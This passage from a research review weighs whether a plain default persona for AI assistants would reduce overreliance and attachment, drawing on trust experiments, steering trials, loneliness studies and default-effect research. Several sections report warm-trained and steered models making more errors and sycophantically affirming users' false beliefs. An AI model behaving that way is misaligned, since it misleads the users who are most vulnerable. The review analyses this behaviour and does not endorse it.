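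Across right and wrong suggestions together, the effect of warmth on agreement was 0.47, which was not significant (p = .077). The separate estimates were nearly the same, at 0.72 for wrong suggestions and 0.66 for right ones, but only the first was significant, with p-values just either side of .05. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this difference in significance and suggest that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when their sources conflict. A simpler reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong.

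There are other reasons for caution. The result on wrong suggestions was the only significant one among five tests of whether warmth affected agreement or accuracy, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This was a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed some of the people who over-relied on the chatbot most. Only people willing to install a browser extension could take part.

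### Differences between people

People's general trust in chatbots mattered about as much as the chatbot's style. Each standard deviation of trust added 0.71 to the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong suggestion. With a neutral chatbot, someone one standard deviation below average in trust would agree about 21% of the time, compared with about 53% for someone one standard deviation above. Yazan and colleagues treat this as trust people had before the task, but they measured it afterward, so using the chatbot may have affected how much trust participants reported.

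People's judgement of whether the chatbot could handle the question mattered much more. Someone who thought a question was one standard deviation harder than average for the chatbot would accept a wrong suggestion only about 8% of the time. The researchers also measured this judgement after each answer, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Still, this result fits the multi-country experiment, in which human-like design changed neither perceived competence nor trust. If people mainly consider whether an assistant is likely to know the answer, its manner will have limited influence.

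The tracking data show that many participants had consistent habits. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 never visited one. Some of those 63 consulted another AI tool instead, but 28% of all participants opened no outside source. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary websites and more likely to ask the chatbot for more information. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked.

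The neutral chatbot did not lead significantly more people to check its answers, which is discouraging for the proposed default because a plain persona is supposed to make people more careful. Any benefit would have to come from how people weighed what they found. Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict greater accuracy either, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

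Most participants didn't seem to notice the role of warmth. When Yazan and colleagues asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its manner, and four of those disliked it. One said it was often wrong despite being so cheerful. If warmth affects people without their noticing, questionnaires about trust would miss it, which could help explain why the trust experiments and this one had different results. But the two kinds of study also used different tasks, and the effect on agreement may be smaller than it appears.

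### Rejecting right answers

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting an assistant's output when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. By that standard, an intervention that makes people accept less advice, whether good or bad, is not an improvement. A patient who ignores a chatbot's correct advice to see a doctor can be harmed as much as one who follows its bad advice to stay at home.

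*The Decision to Verify* found that underreliance was common. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject a correct suggestion. By default, 31 people said they distrusted chatbots and 19 said they trusted them. One participant said chatbots "were mostly wrong", although this one was right half the time.

If warmth raises agreement with right and wrong suggestions alike, its value depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose it is right 90 times in 100. Based on the percentages in the table, the warm chatbot's users would accept about nine more of its 90 right answers. They would find the truth less often in the ten cases where it was wrong, but they would lose less than one correct answer that way, so they would be better informed overall.

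Neither of the two effects behind this calculation is statistically significant, so it doesn't show that companies should add more emojis, but it does show that a plain default could have a drawback, which would grow as assistants became more accurate. The case for accepting that drawback is strongest for topics where one bad answer does more damage than many good answers can make up for, such as medicines or threats of self-harm, and weak for general knowledge.

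### Warmth can make the model worse

So far only the assistant's manner has changed, but in practice making a model warmer can change its answers too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style while trying to preserve their content, then fine-tuned five models on them (GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Mistral model and a Qwen model). They compared each warm model with its original on questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

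The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time depending on the task, so for some tasks this was a large change.

The gap grew when the researchers added a personal remark to the question. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. A summary of the same title by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call the claim a hoax, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

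Several checks suggest that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the extra errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. The warm models mostly did as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, so a company that relied on such tests could easily miss the problem.

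The cold models suggest that developers can train a model to be plain without making it less accurate. Ishikawa and colleagues' human-like models were also less truthful, but they were less sycophantic, while warmth training made models more sycophantic. This is possibly because the two teams trained different traits. A model can claim to fear death and still contradict the user, whereas a model that has learned to comfort people may avoid contradicting them.

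A warm assistant can do harm even if users trust it no more than a plain one, because it makes more mistakes. If two people believe everything their assistants tell them, the one with the warm assistant will end up with more false beliefs than the one with the plain assistant. The problem is greatest for people who are sad or already mistaken, whom a protective default is most meant to help.

Whether a plain default would avoid the problem depends on how the company builds it. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to ask ordinary models to be warm, accuracy also fell in some cases, by up to 14 points for Qwen when the user held a false belief. The effect was generally smaller and less consistent than with training. If the warm style comes only from an instruction, leaving that instruction out should avoid most of the loss. If the company has trained warmth into the model and then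 adds a plain preset, the preset might remove the emojis but not the extra mistakes. The experiments don't test this second setup, which is probably the easiest for a company to offer.

### How large is the effect?

In casual conversation, the best estimate of a human-like style's average effect on trust is close to zero. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did not detect a change, although their experiment was large enough to detect even a modest one. Style may still matter more to particular groups. For example, adolescents' trust ratings of relational and plain chatbots are relevant to who would leave a protective default. Effects that build up over weeks would also not appear in a single short chat.

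For hard factual questions, a very warm style may increase acceptance of wrong answers by several percentage points. The estimate of about 10 points across a group is probably too high, because small studies that just reach significance tend to overestimate effects. Changing the default would also usually involve a smaller contrast than the one Yazan and colleagues tested, since few general-purpose assistants open every answer with "Amazing question!" A reasonable guess is that replacing an ordinary friendly assistant with a plain one would reduce accepted errors by a few points, though the evidence is also consistent with no reduction.

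It isn't clear who would benefit most from the proposal. In a log-odds model, style has the most effect on people who are undecided, and little on those who accept or reject nearly everything. The proposal would therefore do little for many of the most trusting users, whom it is most important to reach. Style may still influence people who check their answers, because they have to decide which to believe when a website and a friendly chatbot disagree.

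The evidence about users is thinnest for the tasks where overreliance matters most. None of these experiments measured whether warmth leads someone in distress to follow bad medical or financial advice. The multi-country experiment avoided sensitive subjects, and the questions about tigresses and dolphins had little at stake beyond ten pence each. For high-stakes tasks, the evidence that warm models make more mistakes supports a plain default better than the evidence that warmth makes people more trusting.

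A plain assistant would also still be persuasive, because it would still hold a conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments with language-model advisers whose advice was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Conversations with these advisers changed people's answers substantially more than fixed written hints did, and more than conversations with human advisers. A plain assistant doesn't compliment users or claim to have feelings, but it can still answer every objection they raise, immediately and fluently.

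## Does a human-like style create attachment over weeks of use?

Testing whether a plain default would prevent emotional dependence requires trials that randomly assign people to a more or less human-like assistant and follow them for weeks. In the largest such trial, a month with a human-like assistant left people somewhat sadder to lose it and more interested in AI companionship, but had no measurable effect on their loneliness or mental health. The experiments on trust and wrong answers can't test for dependence, because ten minutes with a chatbot is too short for anyone to develop it.

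### A month with a steered model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a version of Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled its style with activation steering, using a pattern v that pushes the model towards seeking a relationship with the user. They added v to the activations h at one layer, multiplied by a strength λ:

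h ← h + λv

Each participant got a model steered at one of five strengths (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). At λ = 1, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and took a personal interest in the user. At λ = 0 it behaved normally, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Steering suits a long trial because users can't easily undo it. When simulated users asked for a different manner, steered models barely changed, while models following a style prompt changed a lot.

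The researchers also chose at random whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

Their main comparison is between the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) and the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). On a scale of 0 to 100, people with the relationship-seeking versions agreed 6 points more strongly that they felt sad when the week's conversations ended. The table shows other outcomes on scales of the same length, with the effect of topic for comparison.

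| Outcome | Relationship-seeking style, compared with avoiding | Personal topics, compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the assistant as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Feels understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Expects to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Relies on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Feels comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |

Style had more effect than topic on how people saw the assistant, but topic had more effect on how much they relied on it. The measure of reliance combines wanting to talk to the assistant between sessions with having used its information or advice, so it includes sensible use. Still, if people discussed their marriage problems with a plain assistant every evening, topic, the larger influence on reliance, would remain.

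The relationship-seeking versions also lost much of their appeal. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at parting rose in every group, slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the assistant. Kirk and colleagues liken this pattern to addiction, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

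Researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose while their liking for the assistant fell. About 25% of people given a relationship-seeking version fell into this group, compared with 21% of those given a relationship-avoiding one, or one more person for every 23. When the relationship-seeking style was combined with personal topics, it was one more person for every 11.

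"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. Sadness rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of participants would show both, but only 23% did. Someone whose sadness at parting rises from 30 to 35 as the novelty wears off hasn't necessarily been harmed or given up any friends.

In the trial, style had no detectable effect on average on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connections). The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Participants who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

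### Moderate warmth has the largest effect

Attachment did not rise steadily with human-likeness. Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve of this form:

outcome = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For most measures of attachment, b₁ was positive while b₂ and b₃ were negative, so the curve rises from the cold end and turns down before full warmth. It peaked at around λ = 0.5, as did ratings of how engaging the model was. The study tested only five strengths, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop beyond it to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that almost-human robots can cause. The drop also fits the finding that readers were put off by chatbots that claimed to have a relationship with the user.

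Commercial assistants are fairly close to the peak. The team scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at about λ = 0.28. Because the curve is nearly flat around the peak, making an ordinary assistant slightly less warm would probably do little to reduce attachment. Toning down a very effusive companion might even increase attachment. A default persona would have to be much plainer than current assistants to make a difference.

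At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking versions but also fairly common with the coldest one, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly overall. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. The plain persona that safety advocates propose is polite and can acknowledge that a user is upset, so it is probably warmer than the coldest version.

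### Voice and text

The other large trial of style gives less support to the idea that human-likeness causes dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

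The first version of the paper reported that people in both voice groups were slightly less dependent on the chatbot at the end than people in the text group. On a 1-to-5 scale, the coefficient was −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one. If human-like cues caused dependence, the engaging voice should have produced more of it.

However, those estimates hold daily use constant, and the assigned mode itself changed daily use. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Four minutes a day is typical for the text group but less than most people used the engaging voice, so comparing people with equal use means comparing different kinds of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent. In a later revision, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

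This is only weak evidence that style doesn't matter. The text group used ordinary ChatGPT, which was already friendly, so nobody in the trial used a text assistant with a plain style. Voice also differs from text in ways other than warmth.

### Time spent with an assistant

In Fang and colleagues' best-known finding, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started. But participants chose how far to go beyond the five-minute minimum, and their averages ranged from about one minute a day to 28. Someone whose relationship breaks down in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also become lonelier, without either causing the other. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang said the researchers were wary of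 people concluding too much from this link about the effects of heavier use.

Surveys that follow people for longer have the same difficulty. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increases in social chatbot use predicted greater loneliness on one measure, while on a broader measure, feeling less connected predicted later increases in use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) linked sustained companionship on Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, to lower wellbeing about a year later. Only 37% of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the researchers could partly adjust for who had dropped out, but not fully.

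Two trials avoid the problem by assigning use at random. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the study had 12,365 participants and that those assigned to the conversations found them pleasant. Fréget told her that some conversations may prolong rumination and make people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

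The other trial, reported by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also met more people in person. Among those who answered a survey two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

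Both results suggest that using AI can make people lonelier, but neither trial varied the AI's style. Most of Zhao and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help. A plain assistant would answer the same questions, so it could displace those conversations just as well.

Style could still matter indirectly if a warmer assistant keeps people talking longer. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the engaging voice added about 36 seconds of use a day compared with the neutral one. That is too little to explain much, though participants paid to complete a daily task may respond to style differently from someone talking to an assistant alone late at night.

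### Flattery, memory and repeated use

"Human-like" covers several features that might affect attachment differently. Kirk and colleagues' steering, for example, changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In checks on the model slightly beyond the range that participants used, sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the attachment in their trial may therefore have come from the assistant agreeing with people.

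Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI, for three weeks. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. All three versions had the same instructions on tone and differed only in whether they affirmed the user's views.

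Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's willingness to ask the chatbot for personal advice and their willingness to ask friends or family. The effect was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. People who used the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. These effects were no stronger among people with weak social ties.

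The effects are small, and the researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery was most likely to matter. But affirmation alone produced these effects, without claims of feeling or promises of loyalty. A plain default with no rule on flattery could still affect attachment in this way.

Attachment can also grow without any special design. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, and some had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, whichever type they used. Everyone used a chatbot, so part of that rise may reflect growing familiarity with the task. But if repeated conversation is enough to create some closeness,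 a plain persona would reduce attachment but not prevent it.

### What warm chatbots do for lonely people

A plain default would also have a drawback, because warm chatbots can make lonely people feel better. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested this in several experiments. The researchers built a chatbot on GPT-3 to be caring and friendly, with human-like cues such as typing indicators and delayed replies, according to a summary by Sasin, a business school in Bangkok. It relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person did, and better than other common technologies. A regular AI assistant, the most relevant comparison for a plain default, also reduced loneliness, but only slightly, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

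Other evidence supports this. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which people who used Replika, a companion app, were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and became less lonely. Neither result shows how much of the benefit came from the chatbot's warmth rather than from having something to talk to.

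Trials lasting weeks are less encouraging. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports on 296 first-year students who spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. A UBC News article of the same title (2026) reports that the chatbot improved students' mood more than journaling did and expressed more empathy than the human partners. Students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue afterwards.

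Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared ten minutes a day of Replika with ten minutes a day of word games for 21 days. They found no significant effect on loneliness or social health, but the 155 participants who finished, out of 183, were too few to detect an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

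People who saw Replika as more human-like said that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that chatbots affect people's social lives because people anthropomorphise them. But they didn't assign anyone to anthropomorphise, and people who wanted company at the start anthropomorphised more. Wanting company may lead people both to see a chatbot as more human-like and to feel more helped by it.

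Much of the disagreement about benefits may come from measuring them at different times. A warm chatbot can lift someone's mood on a bad evening without making them any less lonely two weeks later. In one trial, Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking versions of a chatbot improved mood by 2.5 points more per conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month, and wellbeing was no better at the end.

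A plain persona would therefore give most users somewhat duller conversations and less comfort in the moment. It wouldn't necessarily give them worse help, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions almost equally helpful. The loss would be more serious for someone who has nobody to text, because the researchers in the UBC trial supplied the student partner who did better than the chatbot.

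### Losing a familiar persona

Removing a persona that a user already knows can cause harm that never offering it would have avoided. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Laestadius and colleagues on emotionally dependent Replika users, who described intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites accounts of "genuine grief" and serious mental health crises after companies removed companions' affectionate behaviour or started charging for it. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that users can have similar feelings about general-purpose assistants.

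These accounts come from people who were already attached, so they show how severe the harm can be but not how common it is. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, going without AI for two weeks had no significant effect on people's emotional state. But all the participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and the people most attached to a chatbot may have refused.

A company introducing a plain default could avoid most of this harm by applying it only to new accounts, but people who are already dependent would keep the warm style. Switching everyone overnight would reach them, but it could cause the crisis the default was meant to prevent. A gradual change with notice might be kinder, though no trial has compared ways of withdrawing a persona.

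### A conditional cause

For the average adult who talks to an assistant for a few minutes a day, style is a weak cause of attachment, and no trial has shown it to cause emotional dependence that harms users or displaces other relationships. Its effect on attachment is larger when people bring personal problems to the assistant, peaks at moderate warmth, and seems to need repeated contact. When Kirk and colleagues gave a separate group a single session, style had no significant effect on the group's interest in AI companionship a month later.

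The trials provide much less evidence about the people at greatest risk. Participants were paid adults who had short conversations, mostly for a month or less, while some users of companion apps talk for hours a day over years. The trials are also too small to detect rare harms. If a warm style made one user in a thousand seriously dependent, it would have affected only about one of the roughly 800 people who had a relationship-seeking version in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and the averages would have looked the same.

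## How strong are default effects, and how long do they last?

A plain persona can only help the people who keep it. Its advocates expect most users to keep it because of the default effect, and the best-known illustration of that effect is organ donation. Registration rates are in the high nineties in countries where people are donors unless they object, and in the tens where they have to sign up. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) note in *When and why defaults influence decisions* that teachers of the subject often show these figures.

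Most defaults have a smaller effect than that, and some have none. A default can also lose much of its effect within weeks, or keep affecting people's choices without improving the outcome it was meant to improve, as with organ donation.

### Why people keep a default

Researchers usually explain default effects by the effort of switching, people's tendency to read a default as a recommendation, and their use of it as a reference point for judging other options. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about an assistant's persona.

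Switching takes effort, even if only a few seconds. If that effort keeps people on the default, how long they keep a plain default persona will depend mostly on how hard the company makes it to switch. Governments can also make opting out harder. Chileans could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later they needed a notarised statement.

People also tend to read a default as advice from whoever set it, so defaults work better when people trust the source. A user who thinks OpenAI made ChatGPT plain for her own good might leave it that way. If she thinks the company did it to avoid lawsuits, or sees OpenAI advertising the friendly version, she has less reason to keep the default.

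A default also becomes the thing people compare alternatives with. *Beyond Standard Defaults* (2026), a study of green shopping, explains that giving up a default feels like a loss, and that people generally mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. A new user would compare alternatives with the plain persona, but someone who has talked to a warm ChatGPT for a year would compare them with the warm one, even if it is no longer the default setting. New users should therefore be more likely than existing users to keep a plain default, and the backlash over GPT-4o fits that prediction.

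### The average effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

The number d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which is hard to picture when the choice is yes or no. For such choices, researchers can calculate it from the share of people who end up with an option when it is the default (p₁) and the share who end up with it when they have to opt in (p₂):

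d = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Working backwards from d = 0.68 gives these figures:

| Have the option when it is opt-in | Have it when it is the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 24 points |
| 10% | 38% | 28 points |
| 30% | 63% | 33 points |
| 50% | 81% | 31 points |
| 80% | 98% | 18 points |

In the 38 sets of results with yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. So if 30% of users would turn on a plain persona themselves, making it the default would leave roughly 60% of users with it, assuming an average effect.

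However, the effects of defaults vary widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant and two were significantly negative. An estimated 98% of the variation between results came from real differences rather than chance (I² = 98%). The interval of 0.53 to 0.83 shows the uncertainty about the average effect, and is a poor guide to what any particular default will do. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) cites a study of parents deciding whether their sons should have the HPV vaccine. When vaccination was the default, 52% accepted it, compared with 75% when they had to opt in.

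Jachimowicz and colleagues examined why default effects vary and found larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices, possibly because people care less about which product they get. For most users, a persona is probably closer to a consumer choice.

Two trained raters also judged how far each default relied on the three causes. Defaults that implied a recommendation or looked like the status quo had larger effects, while the effort of switching made no detectable difference. The result for effort is weak because the raters had to guess from descriptions of the studies, and few studies had made switching hard. The number of menus could therefore still matter. Even with all these factors in the analysis, I² was 92%.

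### Time to think

White and colleagues suspected that defaults work best on people in a hurry. They gave participants a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to charity. The default was to donate for some people and to keep the money for others. Some had two seconds to decide, while others had as long as they liked.

In a pooled analysis of experiments with 2,359 participants, 78% of people given two seconds to decide donated when donating was the default, and 33% donated when it wasn't. Without the time limit, the figures were 61% and 51%, so the default effect shrank from 45 points to 10.

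This doesn't mean that defaults only work on people who are rushed. In two of the experiments, people with unlimited time took about six seconds on average, and little was at stake. In two earlier experiments, people took between 20 seconds and five minutes, and time made no difference. Employees can take their time over a pension plan, yet in a well-known study 86% of new employees joined when enrolment was automatic and only 50% when it wasn't.

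A more important difference is that White and colleagues' participants had to answer a question. A user can go for years without opening an assistant's style menu, and may never give the choice even six seconds of thought. If a company asked people to confirm the assistant's persona at sign-up, and they stopped to think about it, the default would probably matter much less than if the company never asked.

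### Effects that journals exaggerate

Studies that find an effect are more likely to appear in journals, which inflates the average published effect. This is a serious problem in research on nudges, such as defaults and reminders, which change how choices are presented without removing any options.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a large collection of nudge studies. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from d = 0.43 to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. With d = 0.23, a default would raise the share of people choosing an option from 30% to about 41%, instead of 63%.

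Maier and colleagues regard the evidence on structure nudges as undecided, since their intervals run from zero to more than 0.4. Structure nudges also include other ways of rearranging options, so 0.23 isn't an estimate for defaults alone. Jachimowicz and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested their own collection for missing studies. The test suggested that studies with large effects were missing, and adjusting for them raised the average to 0.80. They speculate that researchers don't bother to report yet another successful default, but warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) gives another estimate for defaults, d = 0.58, but it is based on only 14 effects and its interval runs from 0.17 to 1.00.

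DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem by obtaining every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. These averages cover many kinds of nudge, so the effect of a default may differ from 1.4 points, but they are a good reason to distrust the 27-point figure.

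Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, reviews this evidence and concludes that nudges are much less effective on average than people had assumed, though some may still have large effects. Defaults are a plausible exception because they work when people do nothing, whereas a reminder works only if people read it and act. For an untested default such as a plain persona, 27 points is probably optimistic, and the effect could be much smaller.

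### Pensions over several years

Most researchers measure a nudge's effect soon after people encounter it. *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 174 papers on nudges, only 17 of which examined long-term effects. Pensions are among the best places to look for long-term effects because employers keep records for years.

Those records show that people without a default can catch up. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US economics research organisation NBER, includes figures for employees hired before automatic enrolment began. About 55% had joined the pension plan after two months, and 80% after 20 months. Automatic enrolment got people in sooner, but many of them would have joined eventually without it.

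In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied the effect on employees' savings at nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before.

A projection from the first year of employment, which assumed that most people would accept the yearly increases, suggested that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. The full calculation gave 0.6%. Employees without the defaults raised their own contributions over time, and many employees with the defaults refused the increases. Many people also changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and employees who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts.

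The refusals of automatic increases are the most relevant result for a persona. Earlier research had found that about 85% of employees accepted the increases, but for most employees it could count only opt-outs made before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues looked at what happened after that point and found that, across 21 firms, 43% of employees had the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Vanguard, a large pension administrator, has reported higher acceptance, at 60% to 63% over three years. Choi and colleagues suggest the difference may be because employees at the firms they studied were more aware of each increase.

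People may likewise accept a plain persona when they sign up, because they lose nothing by doing so at that point, and drop it the first time they want company. A company that counted how many users still had the plain setting after a week could badly overestimate how many would keep it.

A default can last longer if people lose something by leaving it. In the United Kingdom, the minimum default pension contribution rose from 2% of income to 5% and then 8%, without a significant increase in opting out. But opting out also meant giving up a growing employer contribution, and a plain persona offers no comparable reward for staying.

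### Search engines over two months

The closest evidence from software is a field experiment by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They recruited Americans who used Google or Bing on a computer, recorded their searches with a browser extension, and followed them for two months. The final analysis covers 1,461 people.

The researchers offered one group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After the two days, participants received no more payments for using Bing and no instructions to switch back. Bing's share of searches among those who had accepted then fell as follows:

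| Time since the change | Bing's share |
|---|---|
| Start | 100% |
| One week | 66% |
| Two weeks | 60% |
| Two months | 46% |

Much of the loss came in the first week. Bing's share across the whole group, including people who had turned down the offer, levelled off at about 40% after four weeks.

That is a large effect, because hardly any of these people would have chosen Bing beforehand. When the researchers asked another group of Google users which search engine they wanted and showed them how to set it, only 1.2% chose Bing. In the exit survey, 42% of people in the default group who were still using Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it.

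People can come to like a default once they have tried it. In another group, Google users who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks then had to choose a search engine again, without payment. A third chose Bing, and 66% of those who stayed said in the exit survey that it was better than they had expected. Similarly, some people who would never pick a plain persona from a menu might find after two weeks that they prefer shorter answers without compliments.

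To separate these reasons, Allcott and colleagues built a model of how people leave a default. In simplified form, it is:

share who leave = (1 − φ) × S

Here φ is the share of people who never think about the setting, and S is the share of everyone else who like the alternative enough to switch. The researchers estimated φ at 34%. If φ were the same for personas, about a third of users would keep a plain default even if everyone preferred the warm style.

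They also found that the effort of switching, a handful of clicks, was negligible. People stayed with a search engine they didn't prefer mostly because they didn't think about changing it. In a chatbot, moving a style menu one level deeper might therefore make little difference, while a message such as "Would you like me to be friendlier?" could undo much of the default's effect by making people think about the setting.

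Default effects also depend on how much people care about the choice. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share to 31%, which means many of them were close to indifferent. But offering $25 raised it only to 74%. Someone attached to a warm assistant is probably more like the people who refused $25 than those who switched for $1.

A default that keeps people on an option they don't prefer leaves them worse off. The model predicts that making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year each. If browsers started with Bing and asked people to choose later, Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points and users would be about as well off as before. An assistant could likewise start plain and offer a choice after a few weeks. That would suit users' preferences better than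 a permanent plain default, though it would protect fewer of the people who would choose the warm style.

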